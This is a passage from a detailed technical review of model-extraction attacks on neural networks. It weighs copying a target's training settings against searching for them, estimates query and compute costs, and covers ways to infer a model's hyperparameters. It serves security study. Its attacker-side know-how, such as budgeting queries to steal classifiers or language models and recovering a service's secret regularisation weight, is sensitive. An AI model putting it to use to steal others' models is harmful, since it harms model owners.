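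The update counts may explain this pattern. At the seed stage, copied settings give the substitute only 100 updates, while the search can choose up to 320, or a higher learning rate, if that works better on the held-out seeds. By the last round, every setup gives thousands of updates on a large training set, and digits are easy enough that the exact number hardly matters. If so, an attacker limited to a few hundred queries gains something by searching instead of copying, while one who can make 100,000 queries gains little in agreement.

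The team conclude that the attacker doesn't need the target's learning rate or epoch count, and that the search can give "similar or better results for both agreement and transferability". One clear case is enough to support the first claim, and with the digit target, substitutes whose settings were chosen using 100 labelled images ended up agreeing with the target as often as substitutes that used its own settings. For agreement, the search gave better results early in the attack and similar results by the end.

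The experiment with digits doesn't show that settings far from the target's work just as well. The target's learning rate of 0.001 and its 100 epochs are well inside the search range. The attacker may have ended up near them without inferring anything about the target, because ordinary values tend to suit ordinary networks. A target trained with an unusual learning rate would have been a stronger test. If the owner had found by experiment that only a rate of 0.00001 worked, the search range would have excluded it, and an attacker with inside knowledge might have had an advantage. Or the unusual rate might have suited only the owner's data and been useless to the attacker. The experiment can't distinguish between these outcomes.

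The substitutes also had the target's architecture, which if anything favours copied settings. A learning rate that works for one network may be too high for a deeper one, so an attacker who guesses the wrong architecture has less reason to trust the target's settings. A search doesn't depend on the guess in the same way, because it tests settings on whatever network the attacker is training. The networks were small, with roughly 500,000 weights for digits and 700,000 for road signs. Larger networks may tolerate a narrower range of learning rates, so a poor choice would do more harm, whether the attacker copied it or found it by searching.

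In the same slides, the method of Tramèr and colleagues failed even with the target's own hyperparameters. Seeded with random points, it was still below 7% agreement on digits and below 1% on road signs after about 100,000 queries. The other attacks used different seeds, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of copying the settings, but it does show that the right learning rate helps an attacker little when the data is wrong.

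### The effect of dropout

The searched runs also used dropout, unlike the others. On digits, their transferability rose late in the attack, which Juuti and colleagues attribute to dropout rather than to the learning rate or epoch count. So the search itself may have contributed little to the better transferability. A clean comparison would need copied settings with dropout and searched settings without it.

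The early version of the PRADA paper tested dropout separately, with mixed results. On digits, with seed samples only, substitutes trained with both dropout and the target's probabilities agreed with the target most often, but dropout didn't help targeted transfer. The team suggested that the alterations often use the edges of the image, which are blank in real digits, and that dropout may interfere with learning that structure. On road signs, dropout did help transfer, especially with few seeds, perhaps because it stopped the network from relying on accidental features such as green backgrounds. Yet in their summary of the same evaluation, the team wrote that dropout improved transferability in every setup.

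These findings don't rule out the later attribution, because the early digit result concerns 50 to a few hundred natural images, while the late rise came after many thousands of synthetic ones, when the network had more to overfit. But nobody has shown directly how much of the increase in targeted transferability on digits, from 10.6% to 28.2%, came from dropout and how much from the search.

The confound is less serious for agreement on road signs. In the early experiments, all the training methods, including plain training, reached about 25–35% with 430 seeds, and the team judged that dropout reduced agreement on this task. Dropout is therefore unlikely to have caused the rise from 4.8% to 32.0%, which longer training explains better.

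### Long training and the choice of optimiser

Zhang, Fang and Shi (2021) provide more evidence that copies need different treatment from ordinary models in *Thief, Beware of What Get You There*. They studied attackers who start without pre-trained weights and often without images like those the target was trained on. The targets returned a probability for every class, and the study measured success by accuracy on the original task.

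They trained their substitutes for many epochs and lowered the learning rate very little. In ordinary training this usually causes overfitting, but here the accuracy on test images kept improving. They believe that an attacker who knows little about the target's data does best to overfit to the probabilities.

A list of probabilities holds much more information than a label, so this advice is less odd than it sounds. Suppose the target gives an image a probability of 0.70 of being a shirt, 0.25 of being a coat and 0.05 of being a dress. A substitute that reproduces those numbers has learned how the image relates to all three classes, while one trained on the label alone learns only that it is a shirt, and further training can only make it more certain. The finding may therefore not hold for an attacker who gets only labels. PRADA's experiments suggest that very short training is bad for such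 an attacker too, but they don't show that more is always better, and the search caps training at 320 epochs.

Zhang and colleagues also observed that Adam always produced significantly worse substitutes than SGD. They connect this with the distribution of queries, which shifts more during an attack than that of a fixed training set. They give no accuracies for the comparison, so the size of the effect is unclear. It is also unclear whether they tuned the learning rate separately for each optimiser. The same learning rate produces very different step sizes under the two, so Adam can easily fail at a rate chosen for SGD for reasons unrelated to extraction.

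If the observation holds up, it is a reason not to copy the target's settings that PRADA's comparison could not reveal. The PRADA targets were trained with Adam, and their owner would have had no reason to choose another optimiser. But an attacker who copied all their settings would have copied an optimiser that is worse for extraction. PRADA's search would not have corrected this, because it varies only the learning rate and the number of epochs. Zhang and colleagues recommend a wider search, in which the attacker looks for the best hyperparameters for the available budget and knowledge and keeps adjusting them as the target's answers come in.

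### Training routine at a fixed number of queries

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction*, measured how much accuracy an attacker can gain by changing the training routine while keeping the number of queries fixed. Their targets were ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, image networks with 18 and 34 layers, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain 32×32-pixel colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The substitute was always a ResNet-18.

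One of their changes concerns the target's probabilities. Modern networks tend to be overconfident and put nearly all the probability on one class, so the substitute learns little about the others. The standard remedy in knowledge distillation, where an owner trains a small network to imitate a large one, is to divide the network's raw outputs by a temperature τ before turning them into probabilities. An attacker never sees the raw outputs. Zhu and colleagues prove that the attacker doesn't need them, because the probabilities p are enough to compute the softened ones:

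q_j = p_j^(1/τ) / Σᵢ p_i^(1/τ).

If the target returns probabilities of 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005, a temperature of 10 turns them into about 0.45, 0.29 and 0.26. The order stays the same, but the difference between the second and third classes now has a visible effect on the loss. Higher temperatures sped up training and improved final accuracy on CIFAR-10, with little further change above τ = 10. The target's owner may not have needed a temperature setting, since ordinary training on fixed labels has no probabilities to soften.

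The other change divides the training into two stages. In the first, the substitute trains on random crops of each image, scaled down to 24 pixels square, with the target's labels for the full image. In the last epochs, it trains on full images. Without the first stage, the training loss soon falls almost to zero, and the substitute then learns little more from the target's answers. Varied crops keep the substitute's predictions different from the target's for longer, so it keeps learning from the same stored answers.

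The earlier attack Knockoff Nets copied a ResNet-18 using 50,000 queries on images from the target's own task, and its substitute classified 91.56% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The target scored 94.97%. With the same number of queries, Zhu and colleagues reached 94.11% without the low-resolution stage and 95.48% with it. The version without that stage differs from Knockoff Nets mainly in its temperature. Whether the copy was clearly less accurate than the target or slightly more accurate therefore depended on how the attacker trained it. Zhu and colleagues say earlier attacks failed to match the target because of their training routines.

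The low-resolution stage did not always help. The table below shows accuracy with and without it, first for queries from the target's task and then for 100,000 queries with ImageNet photographs, which an attacker without suitable images might use.

| Task and queries | Target | Target's accuracy | Full resolution only | Low resolution first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, task images | ResNet-18 | 94.97% | 94.11% | 95.48% |
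| CIFAR-10, task images | ResNet-34 | 95.94% | 94.48% | 95.62% |
| CIFAR-100, task images | ResNet-18 | 77.33% | 75.95% | 78.37% |
| CIFAR-100, task images | ResNet-34 | 81.88% | 75.72% | 79.16% |
| CIFAR-10, ImageNet images | ResNet-18 | 94.97% | 94.23% | 94.37% |
| CIFAR-10, ImageNet images | ResNet-34 | 95.94% | 93.22% | 94.01% |
| CIFAR-100, ImageNet images | ResNet-18 | 77.33% | 74.94% | 72.31% |
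| CIFAR-100, ImageNet images | ResNet-34 | 81.88% | 72.71% | 72.34% |

On CIFAR-100, the same change raised the copy's score by 2.4 points when the attacker copied a ResNet-18 with suitable images and lowered it by 2.6 points when the attacker used ImageNet photographs. The target was the same in both cases, so the better way to train depended on the attacker's data. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a longer second stage would recover the loss, which means choosing the number of epochs again for the new data.

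These results measure accuracy, so they show that training matters a great deal for building a good classifier, but they are weaker evidence about how well a substitute agrees with its target. Zhu and colleagues also did not train substitutes with the ResNet targets' recipe, which would have allowed a direct comparison with copied settings.

### Later work on the same comparison

No later study appears to have repeated PRADA's comparison of copied and searched settings on neural networks. The most extensive recent experiment on what helps an attacker, reported in *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025), does not include this comparison. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber ran 180 attack configurations against each of three CIFAR-10 targets. They varied the target, the substitute's architecture, the use of pre-trained weights, the attacker's data, and the number and choice of queries.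 They did not include the target's learning rate or epoch count as factors, and the attacker chooses the hyperparameters.

Two of their findings are indirectly relevant. They advise attackers to fit the substitute's complexity to the attackers' own data rather than to the target, which applies the same reasoning to architecture. They also found that substitutes reproduce the target's correct answers much better than its mistakes. The target's particular training history should show most in its mistakes, so copied settings would have the best chance of helping there. A repeat of PRADA's comparison could measure agreement separately on the images the target misclassifies. It would also need targets trained at very different learning rates, and the same use of dropout in every run.

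The closest thing to a replication is *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025), which studied decision trees and random forests. These models classify an input by a series of threshold tests on its features. Substitutes that reused the target's hyperparameters performed about as well as substitutes trained with default values, and in some cases copying was counterproductive. Tree hyperparameters include limits on tree depth, which constrain the finished model far more directly than a learning rate does, so one would expect copying to help more for trees than for neural networks. The result therefore supports PRADA's conclusion, but only modestly, because trees don't learn by gradient descent and have no epoch count to choose.

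With language models, attackers have further reason to choose their own settings. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), a benchmark that runs several extraction attacks under common conditions, uses a separate learning rate, number of epochs and batch size for each attack. Three of the attacks fine-tune the substitute, continuing the training of an existing model on the target's responses. Another, called GAD, first imitates the responses for one epoch at a learning rate of 0.000005. It then trains two small add-on modules together, a generator that writes answers and a discriminator that judges them. An owner's settings for training a language model from scratch would suit neither procedure well, because the attacker's model has already learned the language and needs only small changes to imitate the target.

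## What the search costs in queries and computation

A search may require extra computation, extra queries, or both. The search by Juuti and colleagues sends no extra queries to the target, and it made an attack on a digit classifier only a few minutes longer than one with copied settings. In other attacks, trying one more candidate means sending thousands or even millions of new queries, which cost money and can be seen by the target's owner.

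### Searches over stored answers

A search can reuse stored answers when the settings don't affect which inputs the attacker sends. This is true of PRADA's seed samples, which the attacker collects before training anything, and of any fixed set of public images. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) ran a small search of this kind as a preliminary experiment in *Data-Free Model Extraction*. They queried a CIFAR-10 target with at most 50,000 images from one dataset at a time, and trained substitutes at four temperatures and under two learning-rate schedules. The eight possible combinations can all share one set of answers, whereas fresh images for each would have taken up to 400,000 queries. The search could not make up for unsuitable images. With photographs of house numbers, the best settings gave 66.6% accuracy, compared with 93.5% for images from the closely related CIFAR-100.

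In PRADA, once the attacker moves beyond the seed samples, it computes synthetic samples from the substitute's derivatives. A substitute trained at a different learning rate produces different samples, so the candidates can no longer share queries. Comparing finished copies from 30 candidates would take about 3 million queries instead of 102,400. At $0.50 per 1,000 queries, the lowest price that Tramèr and colleagues found at Google in 2016, that is about $1,500 instead of $51. Juuti and colleagues avoid this expense by judging every candidate on the seed samples alone.

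### How data-free extraction makes its queries

Attackers who have no natural samples can use data-free extraction, in which a second network, called a generator, makes every query. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, which the attacker sends to the target. The attacker then trains the substitute to match the target's answers more closely, and trains the generator to produce images on which the substitute and the target disagree more.

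Truong and colleagues measure disagreement as

L(x) = Σᵢ |vᵢ − sᵢ|,

where vᵢ and sᵢ are the raw outputs of the target and the substitute for class i, before the conversion to probabilities. The attacker sees only the target's probabilities, but can recover the raw outputs closely by taking logarithms and subtracting their average.

Updating the substitute takes one query per image. Updating the generator takes more, because the attacker needs to know how L changes when the image changes, and this depends on the inside of the target. The attacker estimates it by nudging the image a small distance ε in a random direction u and computing

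(L(x + εu) − L(x))/ε · u.

Averaging over m random directions gives a better estimate and costs m + 1 queries per image. If each round has n_G generator updates and n_S substitute updates, the share of queries that train the substitute is

r = n_S / (n_S + (m + 1)·n_G).

With one generator update and five substitute updates per round, r is 5/7, or 71%, for a single direction and 5/16, or 31%, for ten. So m directly controls how the attacker divides the query budget. To reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, Truong and colleagues needed about 10 million queries with one or three directions and 20 million with ten. Five directions took 16.3 million and eight took 13.8 million, so some of the variation is probably chance.

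The learning rate also changes the queries, though less directly. A substitute trained at a higher rate will disagree with the target on different images, which changes the generator's next update. After a few rounds, two trials with different learning rates are sending the target different images. The attacker can store the target's answers from one trial and train a new substitute on them at a different rate, but this doesn't show how well a full attack at that rate would have gone.

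Truong and colleagues used 2 million queries to copy a classifier of house numbers. The copy reached 95.2% accuracy, compared with 96.2% for the target. On CIFAR-10 they used 20 million queries and reached 88.1%, compared with 95.5% for the target. At the 2016 price per query, these attacks would cost $1,000 and $10,000. They state that the query budgets exclude tuning, and that accuracy seemed sensitive to the settings in preliminary experiments. Running the CIFAR-10 attack once for each of 30 candidate configurations would take 600 million queries.

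Reusing settings published for a similar attack may not be a safe way to shorten the search. The MAZE paper, which describes another data-free attack from the same period, reported that the attack could not learn on CIFAR-10 with very few directions, such as m = 1. Truong and colleagues, who had changed the loss and the optimiser, found that m = 1 worked about as well as any value they tried.

### A grid search that cost more than it saved

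In *Effect of parameter tuning on reducing the number of queries required*, Van Veen (2022) measured both what tuning saves in a data-free attack and what it requires. The work is a small bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, but its appendices give the average result for every combination in the two main grids and list the individual trials of three random searches. The main target classified 99.55% of MNIST test digits correctly. Van Veen attacked it with a modified version of the method above and counted the queries until the substitute reached 95% accuracy. An "epoch" in the thesis is a block of 50 rounds that uses 2,500 queries, so the limit of 50 epochs per trial allows 125,000 queries.

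The grid had 48 combinations: four learning rates for the substitute (0.001 to 0.0085), four for the generator (0.0001 to 0.0004), and three schedules for lowering both during the run. With the lowest pair of rates, the substitute had not reached 95% after 125,000 queries. The best single trials reached 95% in six epochs, or 15,000 queries, which is at least 110,000 fewer.

The grid would have taken 6 million queries if every trial had run to its limit, but stopping trials at 95% accuracy reduced the total by about half. The average epoch counts in the appendix add up to 1,156, or 2.9 million queries for one pass through the grid, and van Veen made three passes. According to the logs of later searches over the same 48 combinations with different optimisers, those that reached 95% used a similar number, 1.5 to 3.8 million. One pass used about 26 times as many queries as the best settings save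 on one target, so an attacker would have to copy at least 27 similar targets with those settings to make up for the queries used in a single pass.

An attacker with a single target has no reason to continue the search after the first success, because every trial is a complete attack that produces a finished substitute. Van Veen's first random search on MNIST drew 25 combinations from wider ranges, and 22 of them reached 95% within the limit. The median was 17 epochs, or 42,500 queries. Based on these figures, an attacker who drew settings at random, and drew again after each failure, would need about 64,000 queries on average. That is about half of what the lowest rates used without success.

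This approach works only if the attacker can tell when the substitute is good enough. Van Veen's program stops when the substitute's accuracy is high enough, but measuring accuracy presumably took real labelled digits, which a data-free attacker doesn't have. Agreement between the substitute and the target on generated images is a doubtful replacement. Truong and colleagues saw no resemblance between their generator's images and the target's training images, so a substitute could agree with the target on generated images and still do badly on real photographs. Cross-validation on natural seed samples doesn't have this problem.

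### Noise and the limits of fine tuning

The figure of 15,000 queries is also optimistic. The combination that won the first pass of the grid needed 7 epochs (17,500 queries) in that pass, 21 (52,500) in the second and 11 (27,500) in the third, though only the random numbers had changed. Van Veen traced the variation to the noise fed into the generator, since six runs with the same random seed were nearly identical. Each pass had a different winner, and the combination with the best average won none of them. It averaged 10.3 epochs, or about 26,000 queries, which is a fairer estimate of what good settings require.

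Even that combination may not be better than its neighbours. Eighteen of the 48 combinations pair a substitute rate of at least 0.0035 with a generator rate of at least 0.0003, and all 18 averaged between 10.3 and 17.3 epochs. Judging by the four of these for which Van Veen lists the separate runs, an average of three runs has a standard error of about three epochs. The 18 averages have a standard deviation of only two epochs, so chance could account for all the differences between them.

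Van Veen concludes that once the settings have the right order of magnitude, more tuning helps little on MNIST. A few trials would have been enough to find settings in that range, and the differences among the other 40 or so were mostly noise. This fits the earlier argument that good settings are likely to span a range rather than a single point.

Van Veen repeated the experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a harder task with small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes. The target was 91.80% accurate. None of the 12 combinations in that grid reached the goal of 60%, so every trial ran to its limit instead of stopping early. The best result from the grid was 39.4%, while random search over wider ranges reached 49.5% with 125,000 queries. Accuracy above 70% took up to 3 million queries. Tuning had a larger effect than it did among the good settings on MNIST, but each trial used more queries and produced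 a poor copy.

### Tuning on a model of one's own

An attacker can avoid these charges by training a stand-in for the target on public data and running the whole search against it, which requires only computation. The attacker has labelled test images for the stand-in, so they can tell which trials succeeded. They then attack the real target once, with the best settings. On Van Veen's equipment, the logged MNIST grids that reached 95% took one to three hours each.

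Van Veen concludes that tuning reduces queries for an attacker who can do it beforehand. This depends on settings tuned on one model working at least roughly as well on another, which the thesis doesn't test. Its two grids allow a rough check, since they share six pairs of learning rates under the same schedule, which lowers both rates at 10%, 50% and 90% of the run.

| Substitute's rate | Generator's rate | MNIST, average epochs to 95% | Fashion-MNIST, average accuracy after 50 epochs |
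|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 0.0004 | 11.7 | 26.5% |
| 0.0085 | 0.0004 | 13.3 | 25.3% |
| 0.006 | 0.0001 | 22.0 | 16.1% |
| 0.0085 | 0.0001 | 24.7 | 19.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.0004 | 36.0 | 13.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | not reached in 50 | 11.3% |

The pairs rank in the same order on both tasks, except that the third and fourth swap places. An attacker who tuned on digits would also have picked the best of these pairs for clothing, even though the clothing classifier was much harder to copy.

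The schedule carried over less well. On MNIST, the grid search tried first lowering the rates at 8%, 10% or 12% of the run, and the choice made little difference. On Fashion-MNIST, delaying the first reduction to 20% of the run, and delaying the later ones too, raised the best pair's average accuracy from 26.5% to 38.7%. An attacker who reused all the MNIST settings would have lost those 12 points without knowing it. However, the accuracies are all low, given that random guessing would score 10%, so they may be a poor guide to the settings for a successful attack.

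Tuning on a stand-in should work best when the stand-in resembles the target in the ways that affect the substitute's training. The two should match in the size and kind of input, the number of classes, and the form of the answers, since probabilities and bare labels may require different amounts of training. The attacker learns all of this from using the service. The difficulty of the task is harder to match, and the schedule results suggest that it matters.

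The attacker controls the other conditions, such as the substitute's architecture and the query budget, and should keep them the same in both attacks. Changing the budget can reduce the benefit of tuning. In van Veen's experiments on Fashion-MNIST, settings found with 125,000 queries had a less visible advantage when the attack was scaled up to 3 million.

Truong and colleagues provide some further support. They report using the same learning rates for both of their targets, 0.1 for the substitute and 0.0005 for the generator, and these worked on house numbers and on the harder CIFAR-10. But the targets were also trained with the same optimiser and a starting rate of 0.1, so this result doesn't show whether the substitute's settings work well in general or because they match the targets' settings.

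### Query counts that leave out the tuning

Published query counts usually describe the final attack, and a reader may mistake them for the total used in the whole effort. *Marich* (Karmakar and Basu, 2023) presents an attack designed to use few queries, about 1,000 to 8,500 in most experiments. The attacker starts with randomly chosen items from a public dataset. In each later round, the attacker picks items for which the substitute model's predictions are uncertain, narrows them to a varied subset, and keeps those closest to earlier queries on which the substitute's and target's outputs differed most.

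For one run, they give the total as

n₀ + γ₁γ₂BT,

where n₀ is the number of initial queries, B is the number of items considered in each round, γ₁ and γ₂ are the fractions that survive the two narrowing steps, and T is the number of rounds. Karmakar and Basu fixed both fractions at 0.8. They chose the other values by line search, which means trying several values of one setting while holding the rest constant. They searched between 100 and 500 for n₀ and B, and between 10 and 20 for T. They also searched for a factor by which B grows from round to round.

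All four settings change how many queries the attack sends. They also affect which queries it sends, because the selection depends on the current substitute, so each trial can require answers the attacker doesn't yet have. The formula covers a single run, and the paper does not appear to count the queries used in the line searches. If the attacker tried five values of each setting, at 8,429 queries per run, the 20 runs would use about 169,000 queries. Storing the answers would reduce that total, because all the queries come from one fixed dataset and many items would repeat, but it would still be well above 8,429.

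An attacker could avoid querying the target during tuning by using the published settings or tuning on a stand-in. The low query count would then be accurate, but the results might be worse than the paper's because the settings were chosen for a different target. Tuning on one target and reporting results on another would measure this effect, but *Marich* does not describe such an experiment.

The paper also lists the learning rate for each experiment, and two of these rates are relevant to whether a substitute needs the same rate as its target. Karmakar and Basu attacked one CIFAR-10 target twice with the same source of queries, using a rate of 0.2 when the substitute was a small convolutional network and 0.02 when it was a ResNet-18. They do not appear to explain how they found these values. If both were reasonable choices, a good rate depended more on the substitute than on the target.

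### What a recipe search costs for language models

An attacker who fine-tunes a language model on stored responses can test new settings without further queries, but each trial takes far more computation than one on a digit classifier. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) estimate that finding a competitive training recipe for LLaMA-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, takes up to 20 days of GPU computation. They argue that this makes the recipe valuable property.

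The estimate assumes an exhaustive grid of 2,496 recipes, which combines 13 learning rates, three optimisers, four values of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), four warm-up lengths and four batch sizes. Each recipe trains for 700 steps at two seconds a step, so the full grid would take 485 hours on two GPUs working in parallel, or about 40 GPU-days. For DistilGPT-2, which has 82 million weights, the same grid takes 12 hours on two GPUs.

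Few attackers would search this way. Rahaman and colleagues describe a procedure that needs less computation, which finds the learning rate first and then tunes the other settings with that rate fixed. For the 7-billion-weight model, the first stage's 13 trials take about five GPU-hours. Trying all 192 combinations of the other settings would take another 75 GPU-hours, so the whole search would take a little over three GPU-days instead of 40. Elsewhere in the paper, they estimate that a full search for a model of this size takes about 57,000 training steps, or only 32 GPU-hours at the same speed. A random search with 30 candidates, the number used in PRADA, would take about 12 GPU-hours if the attacker tested each on a single held-out set. All these figures depend on 700 steps being enough to tell which settings would work well in a longer run.

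### Predicting the learning rate from smaller models

An attacker can save more by searching on a small model and predicting the best rate for a large one. A simple rule of this kind is a power law,

η* = a·N^(−b),

where η* is the best learning rate, N is the number of weights, and a and b are constants. Searches on two small models of different sizes are enough to estimate both constants, and a third gives some indication of whether the rule holds. With b = 0.5, for example, a model with 100 times as many weights needs a learning rate one-tenth as high. With b = 0, the best rate is the same at every size.

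The sweeps by Rahaman and colleagues suggest that b is near zero for fine-tuning. They found the lowest error at a rate of about 0.0002, with training too slow below 0.00001 and unstable above 0.001, and they report that the curve has a consistent shape from 82 million to 7 billion weights. If b is near zero, an attacker could find the rate on DistilGPT-2 and use it for a larger model. At 0.05 seconds a step, 13 trials of 700 steps take less than eight minutes.

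The evidence for this is limited. If the 13 rates cover the paper's main range, from 0.0000001 to 0.001, neighbouring values differ by a factor of about two, and the sweep would miss smaller shifts. The sweep also used only one optimiser, one batch size and short runs. Another recipe in the paper, for a model with 125 million weights, uses a rate of 0.00001, a twentieth of the supposed optimum. An attacker would be better off using a prediction from small models as the centre of a short search on the large one.

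### Random settings as a baseline

Rahaman and colleagues support their claim about the recipe's value by comparing optimised settings with a baseline they call "default". They found no standard defaults for each model and dataset, so they drew the baseline settings at random from their search grid. They measured the results by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token on held-out text, so lower is better.

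| Model and text | Before fine-tuning | Randomly drawn settings | Optimised settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2, WikiText-2 | 102.1 | 175.0 | 48.3 |
| GPT-2, OpenWebText | 36.4 | 36.3 | 28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, WikiText-2 | 25.0 | 93.0 | 18.0 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, WikiText-2 | 24.6 | 385.4 | 11.0 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, OpenWebText | 9.1 | 11.4 | 8.0 |

In 17 of the paper's 19 combinations of model and dataset, the random settings left the model worse than it was before fine-tuning. Any attacker who tested the substitute on held-out text would notice this and try other settings. The comparison therefore shows that bad settings can damage a language model. It doesn't show that an attacker needs the owner's settings, because the optimised recipe came from an ordinary search that the attacker could also run. A fairer baseline would be the result of a small search or a recipe published for a similar model.

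Attackers can find such recipes in research on extraction. The 2026 benchmark of attacks on language models uses a learning rate of 0.000005 for the first stage of GAD. Karmakar and Basu list the same rate for copying BERT, an older text model, with three epochs per round. This rate is one-fortieth of the optimum in Rahaman and colleagues' sweep, so an attacker can't assume that a published rate suits another model and task. But trying five rates between this one and that optimum on a model with 7 billion weights, for 700 steps each, would take about two GPU-hours.

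## Whether the target's settings can be found out, and what that would add

A search gives the attacker settings that work for the substitute, but it reveals little about how the owner trained the target. Recovering the owner's settings is a separate aim. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, likewise distinguishes attacks that recover exact properties of a model, such as its training hyperparameters, from attacks that approximate its behaviour.

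### Predicting settings from a model's answers

In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, Oh et al. (2017) tried to infer a network's design and training from its answers to queries. They assumed that these choices leave traces in the outputs, and trained a second network, a "metamodel", to recognise them. To get examples for the metamodel, they trained 10,000 digit classifiers with randomly chosen options and discarded those with less than 98% accuracy. They then added ensembles, which combine networks that differ only in their random seeds, for a total of 11,282 models whose training they knew.

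In the basic version, every model receives the same 100 images of digits. Each output consists of ten probabilities, so the metamodel gets 1,000 numbers per model and predicts 12 attributes from them. Oh and colleagues trained it on 5,000 models and tested it on 1,000 others. In a stronger version, the training also adjusts the 100 images so that the outputs better distinguish the attributes. The adjusted images may no longer look like digits.

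| Attribute | Options | Chance | Fixed images | Adjusted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | 4 types | 25.0% | 80.6% | 88.4% |
| Dropout | yes, no | 50.0% | 94.6% | 95.8% |
| Max pooling (a layer that shrinks the image) | yes, no | 50.0% | 94.9% | 99.5% |
| Filter width | 3, 5 pixels | 50.0% | 84.6% | 97.7% |
| Convolutional layers | 2, 3, 4 | 33.3% | 67.1% | 80.3% |
| Fully connected layers | 2, 3, 4 | 33.3% | 77.3% | 80.2% |
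| Number of weights | 8 size bands | 12.5% | 41.7% | 45.2% |
| Ensemble | yes, no | 50.0% | 54.0% | 60.2% |
| Optimiser | SGD, Adam, RMSprop | 33.3% | 71.8% | 79.3% |
| Batch size | 64, 128, 256 | 33.3% | 50.4% | 54.3% |
| Amount of training data | all, half, quarter | 33.3% | 73.8% | 84.8% |
| Which part of the data | 7 subsets | 14.3% | 90.0% | 95.6% |
| Average | | 34.9% | 73.4% | 80.1% |

The metamodel predicted two training settings, the optimiser and the batch size, better than chance. The learning rate and the number of epochs were not among the attributes it predicted, because Oh and colleagues kept them fixed at 0.1 and 100 for every network.

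Someone could extend the experiment by training networks at several learning rates, but the batch-size result suggests the rate would be hard to predict. Like the learning rate, batch size affects the finished model only through the path training takes. Even the stronger metamodel predicted batch size correctly only 54.3% of the time, and tended to confuse neighbouring sizes. A metamodel might also mistake a long run at a low learning rate for a short run at a high one.

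The method depends heavily on the probabilities. When the target returns only its most likely digit for each of the 100 fixed images, average accuracy falls to 39.5%, less than five points above chance. Accuracy is 36.1% for the optimiser and 35.3% for the batch size, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Good digit classifiers assign the same label to most images, so their labels are little help in telling them apart. An attacker who sees only labels would therefore learn almost nothing about the owner's training this way. Oh and colleagues also designed single images that each make a network's label reveal one attribute. Such images detected max pooling with 94.8% accuracy, but the optimiser with only 45.7%.

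The attacker's example networks should also resemble the target. In one test, the metamodel was trained on networks that used SGD or Adam with batch sizes of 64 and 128, then tested on networks that used RMSprop with a batch size of 256. For the ten attributes other than optimizer and batch size, the stronger version's margin over chance was 70% of its usual size.

Preparing the examples took 40 GPU-days, while the whole digit attack by Juuti and colleagues, including the search for settings, took 26 minutes. The hardware differed, and a metamodel can be reused on other digit classifiers, but an attacker with one target would need roughly 2,000 times as long to infer some of its settings as to copy it using settings found by search.

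Knowing more about the target can still help. For larger image classifiers, Oh and colleagues used 100 queries to predict which of five architecture families a network belonged to, with 90.4% accuracy. They then altered images using other networks from the predicted family. The target misclassified 85.7% of these images, compared with 82.2% when they used a mix of families. The gain is modest and comes from knowing the architecture rather than the training settings.

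### Predicting settings from the weights

In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) looked for the same kind of traces in the weights themselves. They trained 16,000 small image classifiers with random settings, then trained further models to predict those settings from the weights. These models could infer a good deal about the training from a short run of consecutive weights. The method for drawing the initial weights left the clearest traces, while the differences between optimisers were mostly in the constants that the convolutional layers add to their outputs.

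The learning rate varied from 0.0002 to 0.005 in this experiment. However, Eilertsen and colleagues define their predictors for settings with separate categories, and the learning rate was the only setting they drew from a continuous range. They did not choose epoch counts in advance, because each run ended when it met an early-stopping rule for convergence.

An extraction attacker would gain little from such a predictor. Anyone who has the target's weights doesn't need to copy the model, and applying the predictor to the substitute's weights would only recover the settings the attacker chose.

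### Solving for a regularisation weight

Some settings can be calculated instead of guessed. Many training procedures minimise an objective with two parts,

J(w) = L(w) + λR(w),

where L(w) is the loss on the training data and R(w) is a penalty on large weights, which helps prevent overfitting. The regularisation weight λ, which the owner fixes before training, controls how much the penalty counts. Wang and Gong (2018), in *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning*, use the fact that the gradient of J is zero at a minimum:

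∇L(w) + λ∇R(w) = 0.

If the attacker knows the training data and the finished weights, λ is the only unknown.

Ridge regression with one variable shows how this works. The model predicts y as wx, and training minimises Σ(y − wx)² + λw². Setting the derivative to zero gives

−2Σxy + 2wΣx² + 2λw = 0, so λ = (Σxy − wΣx²)/w.

For the training points (1, 2) and (2, 4), Σx² = 5 and Σxy = 10. If the trained model has w = 1, then λ = (10 − 5)/1 = 5. Without a penalty, the best weight would be 2, since both points lie on the line y = 2x. A penalty with λ = 5 reduces it to 10/(5 + 5) = 1.

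Each of the model's weights gives one equation, and all the equations have the same unknown, λ. Training rarely ends exactly at a minimum, so the equations give slightly different values, and Wang and Gong use least squares to find the λ that fits them best. They tested values of λ from 0.001 to 1,000 on six datasets. For the regression methods, the estimates were within 0.01% of the true value. The attack also worked on small neural networks trained with a penalty weighted by λ.

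The attacker has to know the training data and the algorithm, including the form of the penalty, which rules out most extraction attackers. Wang and Gong consider a different attacker, a customer who uploads data to a training service. The service chooses λ by a secret procedure, and the customer wants the benefit of that procedure without paying to run it on the full dataset. If the weights are also secret, the customer can first recover them with the equation-solving attack of Tramèr and colleagues.

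They tried this on Amazon's service with a dataset about bank customers. Having the service choose λ and train on all the training data cost $1.02. They then had it do the same with 3% of the data, recovered the weights with 200 queries, and solved for λ. Finally, they had the service train on all the data with that value. This cost $0.16 in total, and the accuracy was within 1% of the original. Training on a 15% sample instead cost about the same, but the accuracy was off by 5.1%.

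The λ from a 3% sample is unlikely to be exactly what the service would have chosen for the full dataset. Wang and Gong explain that sampling changes λ only slightly and that the models tolerate small changes. The customer therefore needed only a roughly suitable λ, which a search could also have provided. The attack was useful because it saved the customer from paying for a search on the full dataset.

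### Rounding the weights

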